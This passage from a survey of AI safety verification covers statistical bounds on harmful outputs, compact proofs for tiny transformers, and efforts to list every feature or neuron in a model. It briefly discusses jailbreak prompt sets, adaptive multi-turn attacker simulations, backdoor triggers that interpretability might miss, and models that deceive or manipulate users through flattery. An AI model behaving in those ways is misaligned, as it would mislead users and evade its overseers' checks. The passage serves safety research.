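The guided search did not lower the upper bound of 4.9 per cent, which came from ordinary sampling. A positive lower bound needs only one harmful answer, and a hint about where to look can be enough to find it, but an upper bound has to account for every branch the search hasn't visited. Activations that look harmless in one of those branches don't prove that all its continuations are harmless. A feature could improve upper bounds only if it had a proven link to the output, such as a theorem that the probability of harm stays below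 one threshold whenever the feature stays below another. Nobody has proved such a theorem for these models.

The revision of *BEAVER* compares the two methods on 50 prompts per task, using its own implementation of the guided search. On the toxicity task, with roughly equal budgets, BEAVER proved a risk above 10 per cent on 47 prompts for Google's Gemma-3-12B, and the guided search did so on 20. The comparison favours BEAVER because Nazeri and colleagues designed the guided search for harm far rarer than one answer in ten.

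### From one prompt to a distribution

A developer usually cares about many prompts. One option is to choose a probability distribution D over prompts and bound the chance of harm when the prompt and the answer are both random:

> Pr[ H(x, M(x)) = 1 ] ≤ ε, with x drawn from D

Each sample now consists of a fresh prompt and the model's answer to it. The Clopper–Pearson formula stays the same, so 3 million harmless samples again give a bound of one in a million.

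*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for specifying such distributions. Each program starts from a graph that links related items, such as questions, diseases or road conditions. It picks some connected items at random, inserts them into a template to make a prompt, runs the model, and passes the answer to a judge. It repeats this n times and calculates the interval. The judge must not carry information from one run to the next or change its standards, because either would violate the assumptions behind the interval.

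The same approach works for conversations. Chaudhary and colleagues rewrite a specification that Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*. Its graph contains questions meant to elicit dangerous help, and lines connect questions with similar meanings. The program picks a first question at random, then a neighbour of it, then a neighbour of that one, without repeats. The model sees the earlier conversation each time. The run passes only if the judge finds all three answers safe:

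> Pr[ J(r₁) = 1 and J(r₂) = 1 and J(r₃) = 1 ] ≥ 1 − ε

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the model's answers, and J returns 1 for a safe answer. In another version, the next question is less similar to the attacker's real goal if the model refuses and more similar if it complies. This fairly realistically imitates a person who backs off and tries again, and it partly addresses harm that builds up over several turns.

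Most of the published results prove that a model is unsafe. Chaudhary and colleagues found with high confidence that Qwen-VL, a model that reads images, responded safely and correctly at most 10 per cent of the time in simulated driving scenes with a right turn in the rain. They also combined their language with BEAVER and found, with 95 per cent confidence, that Qwen3-4B had at least a 24 per cent chance of revealing private email information when given a prompt drawn from a distribution of adversarial prompts.

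The revision of *BEAVER* uses the same combination on a larger scale. For each task, it draws 300 prompts, verifies each separately, and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of prompts where the probability of harm is proven to exceed 10 per cent. On toxicity, the 95 per cent interval was 14 to 23 per cent for Qwen3-4B and 90 to 96 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B.

The upper ends of these intervals may be too low, because they count undecided prompts as not risky. On the code task, BEAVER proved 103 of the 300 prompts risky for Qwen3-4B, which gives an interval from 29 to 40 per cent. Another 143 prompts were undecided. If all of them were risky too, the share in the sample would be 82 per cent.

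### Why an average does not bind an attacker

The two kinds of certificate differ from the original claim in what they say about x:

| Claim | Formula |
|---|---|
| One prompt | Pr[ H(x₀, M(x₀)) = 1 ] ≤ ε |
| A distribution | Pr[ H(x, M(x)) = 1 ] ≤ ε, with x drawn from D |
| No harmful input | For every x in X: Pr[ H(x, M(x)) = 1 ] ≤ ε |

The first bound does not cover a prompt that differs by one word, and the second limits only an average. Therefore, only the third holds against an attacker who picks the prompt.

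The distributions can also cover few inputs. For toxicity, BEAVER's revision uses 5,000 prompts, built by combining 50 requests with various jailbreak instructions. For the conversation specification, a graph of 1,000 questions with ten neighbours each would allow about 90,000 three-question conversations, compared with 10^1500 for three free-form prompts of 100 tokens each.

Chaudhary and colleagues argue that this kind of statistical certificate is the strongest guarantee obtainable for real deployments. They point out that proofs from the weights don't scale and that some local failures are inevitable in such a large input space, so the sensible question is how often failures occur. Their argument is reasonable for ordinary use if D resembles real traffic, but it is too pessimistic about complete systems, because a filter on the answers can enforce its own definition of harm for all prompts.

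If D is uniform over N prompts and the average probability of harm is at most ε, each prompt's probability is at most N·ε, because no prompt can have a negative probability. To guarantee one in a million for each of the 5,000 toxicity prompts, the average would have to be at most 2 × 10^−10. That would take 15 billion samples, all harmless, which is a lot of compute but conceivable. For all 10^500 prompts of 100 tokens, the same argument needs 3 × 10^506 samples, more than it would take to try every prompt once. To estimate the probability of failures too rare to sample, researchers have therefore used the model's weights or extrapolated from smaller tests, but neither method proves a bound.

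## Turning an explanation into a proof: the Max-of-K transformer

Sampling tests prompts one at a time, so it reveals little about prompts nobody has tried. If researchers knew how a model computes its answers, they might be able to check many inputs with a single calculation. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to learn this by working backwards from a network's weights to an algorithm people can follow. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such an algorithm to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers.

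The task, Max-of-K, is to output the largest of K numbers. In the main experiment K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63, which gives 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A computer can test a model on all of them, so Gross and colleagues could compare the accuracy each proof guarantees with the true accuracy. They trained 151 models from different random starting points, each with one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. On average, the models answer 99.92 per cent of inputs correctly.

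### How the model finds the largest number

The model gives each of the 64 possible answers a score, and the highest score wins. Three paths through the network contribute to the scores. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") sets how much weight each input number gets. The OV circuit ("output" and "value") turns each input number into scores for the answers, and the model averages these scores using those weights. The direct path bypasses the attention head and adds scores that depend only on the last number in the sequence.

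In the QK circuit, larger numbers get higher attention scores. Each step up, say from 40 to 41, adds about 1.24 to the score on average. After softmax, a 41 therefore gets e^1.24, or about 3.4, times the weight of each 40. Even in a sequence with one 41 and three 40s, the 41 gets 53 per cent of the weight.

The OV circuit mostly copies. Each number above about 6 raises its own score more than that of any other answer, so the model usually outputs the largest number. The copying is unreliable for smaller numbers, but only about 0.01 per cent of sequences contain only those. The direct path and the order of the numbers make little difference. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention scores that depends on order, accuracy hardly changed.

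This explanation is only approximately true, and a proof has to allow for everything it leaves out.

### From brute force to shorter proofs

Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a program, given the weights of any model of this type, never returns a number above the model's true accuracy. The second is a run of that program on one model. A mistaken explanation can therefore make the bound weaker but not false. The run accounts for nearly all of the proof's length, so Gross and colleagues measure length by counting the run's arithmetic operations.

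The brute-force proof runs the model on every input. The computation required grows as v^(k+1)·k·d, where v is the number of possible tokens (64), k is the sequence length (4) and d is the model's width (32). Because k is in the exponent, the proof soon becomes infeasible for longer sequences.

A much shorter proof, which they call cubic, uses the way attention combines numbers. Leave order aside for now, and fix the largest number m, the last number q and one wrong answer. Each number x in the sequence then makes a separate contribution c(x) to the wrong answer's lead over the right one, once we multiply out the denominator in softmax. The right answer wins if the contributions add up to less than zero. Suppose it wins when the other two numbers are both 10, and also when they are both 30:

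> c(m) + c(q) + 2·c(10) < 0
>
> c(m) + c(q) + 2·c(30) < 0

Averaging the two lines gives c(m) + c(q) + c(10) + c(30) < 0, so we know without running the sequence that the right answer also wins when the other two numbers are 10 and 30. The proof only needs to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers, and there are at most 64³, or about 262,000, ways to choose those numbers. For each choice, it assumes the least favourable order.

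Even shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. Since attention depends mainly on size, they can group all numbers that are at least some gap below the largest and assume the worst case for the group. If a sequence contains a number inside the gap, the proof counts it as a failure. A gap of 5 throughout would count 23 per cent of all sequences as failures before any checks began.

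Other proofs simplify the table of attention scores, which has a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the model might attend to. The table is close to rank one, meaning that each entry is nearly the product of one value for its row and one for its column. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so a proof can calculate with it and bound the remainder.

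The table below shows five of the 102 strategies that Gross and colleagues tried, with bounds averaged over the 151 models. The true accuracy is 99.92 per cent.

| Proof | What it uses | Cost grows as | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | v^(k+1)·k·d | 2^47 (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The three paths | v³k² | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Attention grows with size | v²k² + v²d | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |
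| Low-rank attention | The score table is nearly rank one | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2^22 (4 million) | 67.5% |
| Quadratic attention | The same, with a cheaper bound on the remainder | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2^21 (2 million) | 31.6% |

The cubic proof's bound is less than 5 percentage points below the brute-force result, and the proof needs about four million times less computation. At this size, the proofs in the last two rows save no computation over the sub-cubic proof. Their total computation still includes a v²d term because Gross and colleagues found no comparable shortcut for the OV circuit.

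The advantage over brute force grows with K. For K = 20 there are about 10^36 possible sequences, and running them all would take 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3. The cubic proof, which uses the explanation of how the model works, took under two minutes and established an average accuracy of at least 88.4 per cent across all the sequences. The true accuracy is about 99.5 per cent, which Gross and colleagues had to estimate by sampling.

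### Why faithful explanations give better bounds

A short proof has few cases, so each case covers many inputs and relies on a worst-case estimate for all of them. That is why the bounds in the table generally fall as the proofs get shorter.

Gross and colleagues also count how many numbers each proof must take from the model without explaining them. Brute force treats the model as one table of 2^30 numbers, with 64 scores for each input. The cubic proof leaves about 2^14 numbers unexplained, mostly in three 64-by-64 tables. Proofs that explain more of the model tend to be shorter. Across all the strategies, they also tend to give worse bounds, because the researchers used the extra understanding to shorten the proofs further.

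A fairer test compares proofs of similar length. Among the proofs that replace the score table with a rank-one pattern, the bound tended to be tighter for models whose tables were closer to rank one. In one group of proofs, this closeness accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in tightness between models. The likely reason is that the proof uses a worst-case bound for whatever the pattern leaves out, and this remainder is smaller when the table is closer to rank one.

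How a proof uses what researchers know also affects the bound it gives. Suppose one part of a score is y and another is 10 − y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The sum is always 10, but adding the minimum of each part gives a lower bound of 0. Moving the shared part into one term before taking the minimums avoids this loss. Without a trick of this kind, the sub-cubic bound drops from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent with about the same amount of computation.

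### Structureless errors

Removing the main pattern from the score table leaves a remainder that looks like random noise. Gross and colleagues call such remainders structureless errors and consider them the main obstacle to short proofs.

In one model that they examined closely, the remainder changes the difference between two scores in the same row by at most 1.85. A step from one number to the next changes the score by about 7, so the remainder is almost harmless. But finding the 1.85 requires multiplying out four matrices, which the shorter proof is meant to avoid.

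Multiplying out only some of the matrices gives a bound of 5.7, which is still usable. Measuring the largest effect of each matrix separately and multiplying the results gives 43. Two methods whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of parameters give 97 and 2,732. With a bound of 97, the proof cannot rule out that a number 13 below the largest gets more weight. The bound of 2,732 is about six times the difference in score between 0 and 63.

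A simple calculation shows how such losses build up over layers. Suppose a layer adds up 32 small errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are unrelated, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically about √32 × 0.01, or 0.06. A proof with no information about the signs has to allow for 32 × 0.01 = 0.32, which is 5.7 times as much. If the next layer adds up 32 of these totals in the same way, the proof loses another factor of 5.7:

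| Layers | Overestimate at width 32 | Overestimate at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 64 |
| 2 | 32 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 17 million |
| 10 | 34 million | 10^18 |

These figures are only a rough guide, because errors in real networks are not independent like coin tosses. But they show why a model can work reliably even when a layer-by-layer proof gives no useful guarantee. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why the noise cancels. If they are right, even an excellent explanation may not lead to a short proof.

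They suggest that researchers could instead settle for arguments about what typically happens. Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) did this for a Max-of-10 model by treating unknown quantities as independent. Its estimate of the average probability of a correct answer was 99.992 per cent, slightly above the true figure of 99.990, so it could not serve as a proven lower bound.

### Modular addition and permutations

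The Max-of-K models have no multilayer perceptron (MLP), the block of simple nonlinear units that follows attention in a standard transformer. MLPs hold a large share of a language model's parameters, so a proof about a language model would have to account for them.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. The transformer represents numbers as angles, and its MLP, which has 512 ReLU units, mainly doubles an angle. Yip and colleagues found that the units do this by approximating an integral, with each unit supplying the area of one rectangle under a curve.

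The error of such an approximation depends on how the rectangles are spaced and how steep the curve can be. One calculation from the weights therefore bounds the error for all 3,481 pairs of numbers. The bounds were 48 to 70 per cent of the integral's average size, while the actual errors were 3 to 5 per cent. Bounds under 100 per cent are not vacuous, but these are more than ten times the actual errors. They also cover only one step inside the network, so they do not establish how often its final answers are right.

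Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, did obtain bounds on final answers for networks with ReLU units. Their networks have one hidden layer and learn to combine two permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, and therefore 14,400 possible inputs. The verifier works in four steps:

1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised network that follows the proposed algorithm exactly.
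2. It calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others in the idealised network. Because of the algorithm's symmetry, this margin is the same for every input, so one run is enough.
3. It bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts an input as correct if the margin is larger than that difference.

For 45 of the 100 networks, this proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent. In one example it proved 100 per cent accuracy, which certifies that the network is correct on every input. The bound was zero for about half of the networks, and the average bound was 50.4 per cent. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force, so the time saved has little practical value for networks this small.

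The proofs were more useful as a test of explanations. An explanation from earlier research gave a bound of zero for every network. It had seemed consistent with experiments in which researchers altered the network's internals, but Wu and colleagues got similar results on a network where they knew the explanation was wrong. When their own explanation gave a poor bound, they could often find a specific way in which the network differed from it. However, a poor bound doesn't refute an explanation, because the proof may have used estimates that were too loose.

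All these networks are tiny. The largest Max-of-K models have about 13,000 parameters, roughly as many as one ACAS Xu network. The modular addition model has about 200,000, but the bound covers only part of its computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, say that nobody knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models, where superposition adds further noise. They list a forthcoming paper by Jaburi and others on fine-tuning networks to match their explanations. Fine-tuning could shrink the remainders, though the proof would then apply to the fine-tuned network, not the original.

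### From average accuracy to zero failures

The Max-of-K bounds concern the model's average accuracy over random sequences, but the proofs derive them by showing that the model answers correctly on every sequence in particular groups. The proofs therefore also provide a worst-case guarantee for those groups, but not for any other sequences.

For K = 4, the cubic proof leaves about 790,000 sequences unproved, and a computer could easily run the model on each one. For K = 20, it leaves about 10^35, far too many to check this way. If a similar proof covered 99.9999 per cent of the 10^500 possible 100-token prompts, it would leave 10^494 unproved.

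A proof of zero failures would have to cover every input, including close cases such as one 41 and three 40s. For each input, the right answer's lead would have to exceed the largest error the proof can't rule out. The model would also have to make no mistakes, but the Max-of-4 models get about 13,000 sequences wrong on average. Finally, the proof would have to account for rounding, which Gross and colleagues leave to future work.

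A further problem with language models is that harm is much harder to define than the Max-of-K task. "Output the largest number" is an exact rule, so researchers know which mechanism to look for. Explaining how a language model refuses dangerous requests would not be enough, because another part of the network might override the refusal. The explanation would have to cover every mechanism that could contribute to a harmful answer, including any that researchers have not yet found.

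## Listing every feature inside a model

To cover mechanisms that nobody has thought to look for, researchers need to account for everything inside a network. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has explored doing this by listing all of a model's features, the basic units of its computation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, argue that a complete list would provide a "universal quantifier" over these units. A universal quantifier is the "for every" in a logical statement, such as "for every prompt x, the probability of harm is at most ε." There are far too many prompts to check one by one, but there may be few enough features to check that way.

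### From a list to a safety claim

Elhage and colleagues only sketch the idea. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. Find every feature the model can represent.
2. Label each feature with the concept it stands for.
3. Show that the features labelled as harmful play no part in certain circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out one piece of the computation.
4. Conclude that the harmful behaviour cannot occur.

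Elhage and colleagues point out that a model that represents the world will also represent the bad things in it, so showing that it has no harmful features isn't quite the right goal. A model needs some concept of deception to summarise a spy novel or warn a user about a scam. The researchers suggest a subtler claim, that no "deceptive behaviour" feature takes part in circuits X, Y and Z. They describe a list of every feature as a significant step towards such claims, but they don't explain how to get from the list to a proof.

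Olah, who also worked on the 2022 paper, thinks the plan has a significant chance of failing. He adds that the plan might only need to cover "deliberate" failures, though he doesn't know how to define these formally. That restriction would leave out many jailbreaks. A model that explains how to make a nerve agent may be trying to help, and the chemistry features it uses also help it answer a student's question about pesticides. Step 3 is therefore more promising for deception than for dangerous information.

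Superposition makes even step 1 difficult. A network can represent more features than it has neurons, so a list of its neurons is not a list of its features. When Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five rarely active features in two dimensions, it represented all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

In this arrangement, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active at strength 1, each of its neighbours appears active at strength cos 72°, or 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and ignoring anything below zero removes these false signals. But if the two features on either side of a third are both active at strength 1, their sum points exactly along the third direction, with a strength of 0.62. After the subtraction, the third feature wrongly appears active and the two real ones disappear. This error hardly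 matters in training if the two features almost never occur together, but an attacker can look for a prompt that combines them. Elhage and colleagues found preliminary evidence linking superposition to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network.

### What sparse autoencoders have found

Elhage and colleagues describe three ways to deal with superposition: train models that don't have it, recover the features after training, or combine the two. In their toy networks, a penalty on activations removed superposition but made the networks perform worse. Most later work tried to recover the features of ordinary models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Apart from a constant term, the result is:

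> h = f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + … + f_n·d_n + e

Here h is the activation, d_i is the direction of feature i, and f_i is its strength, which is zero for nearly all features at any one time. The error e is the part of h that the dictionary does not reproduce. The dictionary is trained to keep both the error and the number of active features small.

The best-known attempt to list a large model's features is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on one middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and together they explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. If 35 per cent of the variance is unexplained, the error in reconstructing an activation is typically √0.35, or about 59 per cent,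 of the activation's distance from the average activation.

The largest dictionary was also less complete than its size suggests. About 65 per cent of its features never became active in a large sample of text, leaving roughly 12 million in use. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them. Rare concepts tended to require larger dictionaries. They estimated that finding a separate feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require about a billion active features.

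Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a similar estimate in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), suggesting that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the 12 million features cover at most about 1 per cent of them.

The part of a model's activations that a feature dictionary fails to capture affects how well the model performs. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced one layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

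Larger dictionaries reduce the error but may never remove it. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that large dictionaries mostly do poorly on the same pieces of text as small ones. Part of the error stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, which suggests that some of what is missing may not be features of this kind.

### Whether a complete list exists

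Larger dictionaries also split features into narrower ones, so they may replace a feature for dogs with separate features for breeds. Suppose a model represents a chess piece with two colour features and six features for the type of piece. A dictionary could list those eight features, or twelve features, one for each combination, such as "white knight". Both lists reproduce the activations perfectly. The training penalty may even favour the longer list, because that list describes a white knight with one active feature instead of two.

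A feature on the list can sometimes be split into smaller ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues broke a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The list also depends on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point, and found that the dictionaries shared about 30 per cent of their features.

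Olah's partial reply is that features often come in families. Some language models seem to have neurons for "token X in language Y", and one description of that pattern covers every combination. If most features belong to such families, researchers could describe the families without having to agree on how finely to divide them. But they would still have to show that no feature lies outside the families they know.

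A deeper objection is to what critics call the strong feature hypothesis, the claim that everything a model represents has its own direction and a meaning people can understand. If this were true, a large enough catalogue would describe the whole computation. Good evidence supports the weaker claim that many concepts have directions. But a chess program that searches millions of positions can set a trap without containing anything that stands for "trap", because the behaviour comes from the search as a whole. A language model might likewise manipulate users through many small tendencies to agree with and flatter them. Someone who searched its catalogue for a "manipulation" feature would find nothing, and step 4 would lead to a false conclusion.

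### Neurons as a ready-made list

Several researchers argued in 2026 that the model's own neurons are a better place to start. A neuron here is a unit inside an MLP that computes a single number, its activation, and adds that number times a fixed vector to the model's running state. Anyone with the weights can list all the neurons, and together they reproduce the MLP's computation exactly. This would complete step 1 for the MLPs, but attention would need its own analysis.

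Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. On a test of subject-verb agreement, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour. This is evidence against one of the usual objections to listing neurons, that dictionaries describe activations with fewer units. The other objection is that neurons respond to unrelated things.

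Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), goes further and argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the original example, a circuit in an image model that seemed to store a car feature in neurons for dogs. On re-examination, no later neuron recovered the car feature from that mixture. Cammarata argues that neurons instead start with one concept and expand to related ones. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" later detected "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

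In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, Cammarata treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90 per cent of the poles had one main job, another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons, so the unexplained share is between 65,000 and 130,000 poles. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how one counts weak activations and defines a single job.

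The most detailed measurements come from Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper on the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token. Tigges and colleagues ran three kinds of test:

- They set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen blocks to zero. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9 per cent.
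- They traced what makes each neuron fire and what later neurons do with the result. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others.
- They had AI agents write a description of each neuron, and gave the descriptions to another model. It could tell whether a neuron would fire on a passage with 95 per cent accuracy, when the alternative was random text. When it predicted a neuron's activations token by token, its predictions repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

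These results make neurons look much easier to understand than most researchers believed in 2023. But the descriptions work best for strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

The number of neurons needed for each token also grows with the size of the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the first test on 23 open models with up to 35 billion parameters, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many for each token. Any argument about how these neurons interact therefore has to cover more of them in larger models, even if each neuron is easy to describe.

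The main results so far measure different things:

| Model | Units listed | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million dictionary features, one layer | Variance explained | At least 65% |
| GPT-4 | 16 million dictionary features, one layer | Performance using only the listed features in that layer | Similar to a model trained with a tenth of the compute |
| Qwen3-32B | Positive and negative poles of neurons | Share with one main job | About 90% |
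| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Neurons | Repairable damage from removing a neuron that its description can repair | 73% |

None of these results measures the share of prompts that lead to harmful output. A model could have 99 per cent of its neurons explained and still produce harmful output on many prompts through the remaining 1 per cent.

### Labels and unusual prompts

Researchers usually label a feature or neuron by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. These passages come from ordinary text, but an attacker may use strings that appear in no collection. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies to the Goodfire work by asking which distribution of prompts researchers study. Researchers began studying models' internals partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, and good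 descriptions of behaviour on familiar text don't show that they can do this.

Measures of coverage have the same weakness. Suppose a feature is active on only one token in a billion, where it is about as large as a typical activation. A dictionary that missed it would lose only about a billionth of the variance, so a dictionary could explain 99.9999 per cent of the variance and still miss a backdoor's trigger.

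Labels can be incomplete on ordinary text too. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contributes the word "John" when the context is either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap, working in an Anthropic research programme, therefore studied what a neuron adds to the model's state as well as what makes it fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. Its output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

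Listing every feature is the best available answer to the problem of unusual prompts. A neuron's output vector is part of the weights, so its direction is the same for every prompt, and an attacker can change only how strongly the neuron activates. A description of the vector therefore applies to all inputs. However, the description isn't enough to predict what the model will do, because later layers may use the vector differently in different contexts.

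Researchers can also search for unusual inputs. Tigges and colleagues had a model write text from their descriptions of neurons, and this text activated those neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is a demanding test of a description, but it mainly explores inputs that fit the description, and an attack may depend on inputs that don't.

Labour is less of an obstacle than it once was. If an AI agent could study a neuron for one dollar, describing all 1.6 million neurons in Qwen3-32B would cost $1.6 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. But Olah worries that people might not be able to trust an AI that audits other AIs, since it might fail when other safety methods do.

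If a model misbehaves only when the hash of its prompt equals a stored value, as in the earlier example, researchers could correctly label every part of the mechanism and still not know which prompt triggers it.

### How harmless features combine

The last two steps of the argument concern what features do together. If about 300 of 12 million features are active at a time, they can combine in about 10^1,500 ways, far more than the 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens. Listing the features helps only if researchers can reason about them separately. Olah presents being able to do so as the main reason to look for features, since it avoids exploring the enormous space of possible activations.

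Listing every feature in a transformer would not certify that no harmful input exists, because one feature can change what another does. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the prompt, and an MLP neuron may fire only when several features are present. For example, features for encryption, searching through folders and writing a payment message are all useful in ordinary programs, but together they could produce ransomware. Listing the features would be enough if each one added a fixed amount to a score for harm, because the worst case would then be easy to calculate, as it was for the output layer that Kezins and colleagues verified.

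Step 3 of the proposal is about circuits, so it already includes interactions between features, but including them makes the task much larger. With 12 million features, there would be about 7 × 10^13 pairs alone. Most pairs probably never interact in an important way, but a proof would need a general reason to rule them out.

Step 3 also needs a threshold below which an effect counts as "no part". Because features overlap, almost every feature has some tiny influence on every circuit. Unless a proof can show how these influences cancel, it has to allow for all of them adding up, as with the noise-like errors in the Max-of-K proofs. Their sum may be enough to turn a refusal into an answer.

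### Proving a negative

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, has become a prominent sceptic of such guarantees. In 2025 he argued that finding evidence of a deceptive circuit is much easier than showing that none exists, because researchers may always have missed one. He asked whether understanding 90, 99 or even 99.99 per cent of a model would be enough to be sure. Nanda suspects that models combine some clean structure with a long tail of special cases and half-learned patterns. He guesses that important abilities such as deception belong to the clean part, but he isn't certain.

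The arithmetic supports his concern about small remainders. If a dictionary explained 99.9 per cent of the variance, the length of the error would still be about √0.001, or 3.2 per cent, of the activation's length. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a vector's component along any one direction is typically about 1.6 per cent of its length. An error that pointed along one harmful direction could be twice as large as the activation's typical component in that direction.

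One reply is that researchers could run only the part of a model they understand. If they understand 99.9 per cent of it, a deceptive circuit hidden in the other 0.1 per cent would then have no effect. Nanda disagrees, given what researchers currently mean by understanding a model, because the exact strengths of the features could carry information that the labels leave out, and some features may not mean quite what researchers think. He accepts that a stricter definition might fix this, but the understood part could still consist of many simple rules that do something unexpected together.

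The reply changes the problem in a useful way, because the certificate would now cover a simpler model chosen for its clarity. The drawback depends on how much performance that model loses. For GPT-4 in 2024, relying on the listed features in a single layer reduced performance about as much as cutting training compute by 90%. Removing weak neuron activations reduces performance far less, but the remaining neurons still need an explanation that covers all prompts.

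Nanda also said that his view might turn out to be wrong if large numbers of highly capable AI systems worked on the problem. They might inspect every feature in detail or find quite different methods, and he felt unable to predict the result.

### Ambitious and pragmatic research

Amodei wrote in a 2025 essay that people can currently learn that a jailbreak exists only by finding one that works. He suggested that if they could look inside models, they "might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks". Taken literally, blocking all jailbreaks would come close to certifying that no harmful input exists.

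Amodei's more concrete goals are weaker. He hopes for something like a brain scan that has a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including lying, power-seeking and weaknesses to jailbreaks. Anthropic's stated target for 2027 was that interpretability should reliably detect "most model problems", and Amodei said he would bet strongly on a sophisticated and reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years. Such a scan could be very valuable before a model's release, but a method that detects most problems could still miss one in a particular model.

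Google DeepMind's team had meanwhile lost confidence in the more ambitious programme. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead" and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from reverse-engineering whole models to what they call pragmatic interpretability, in which they choose specific safety problems and measure whether their methods help solve them. The team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own, and found that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act in complex environments.

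Sparse autoencoders were a major reason for this change. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalls that his team spent much of 2024 trying to make dictionaries better at reproducing activations in an interpretable way. He doesn't think they learned much in the first half of the year. They made more progress when they asked what the technique could do and tested it on tasks with objective answers.

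Anthropic has since moved in a similar direction. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, its team used to focus mainly on breaking models down completely into understandable parts, but over the past year it has given more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the outputs may miss signs of trouble. Another is the need to find out why models have misbehaved in real incidents.

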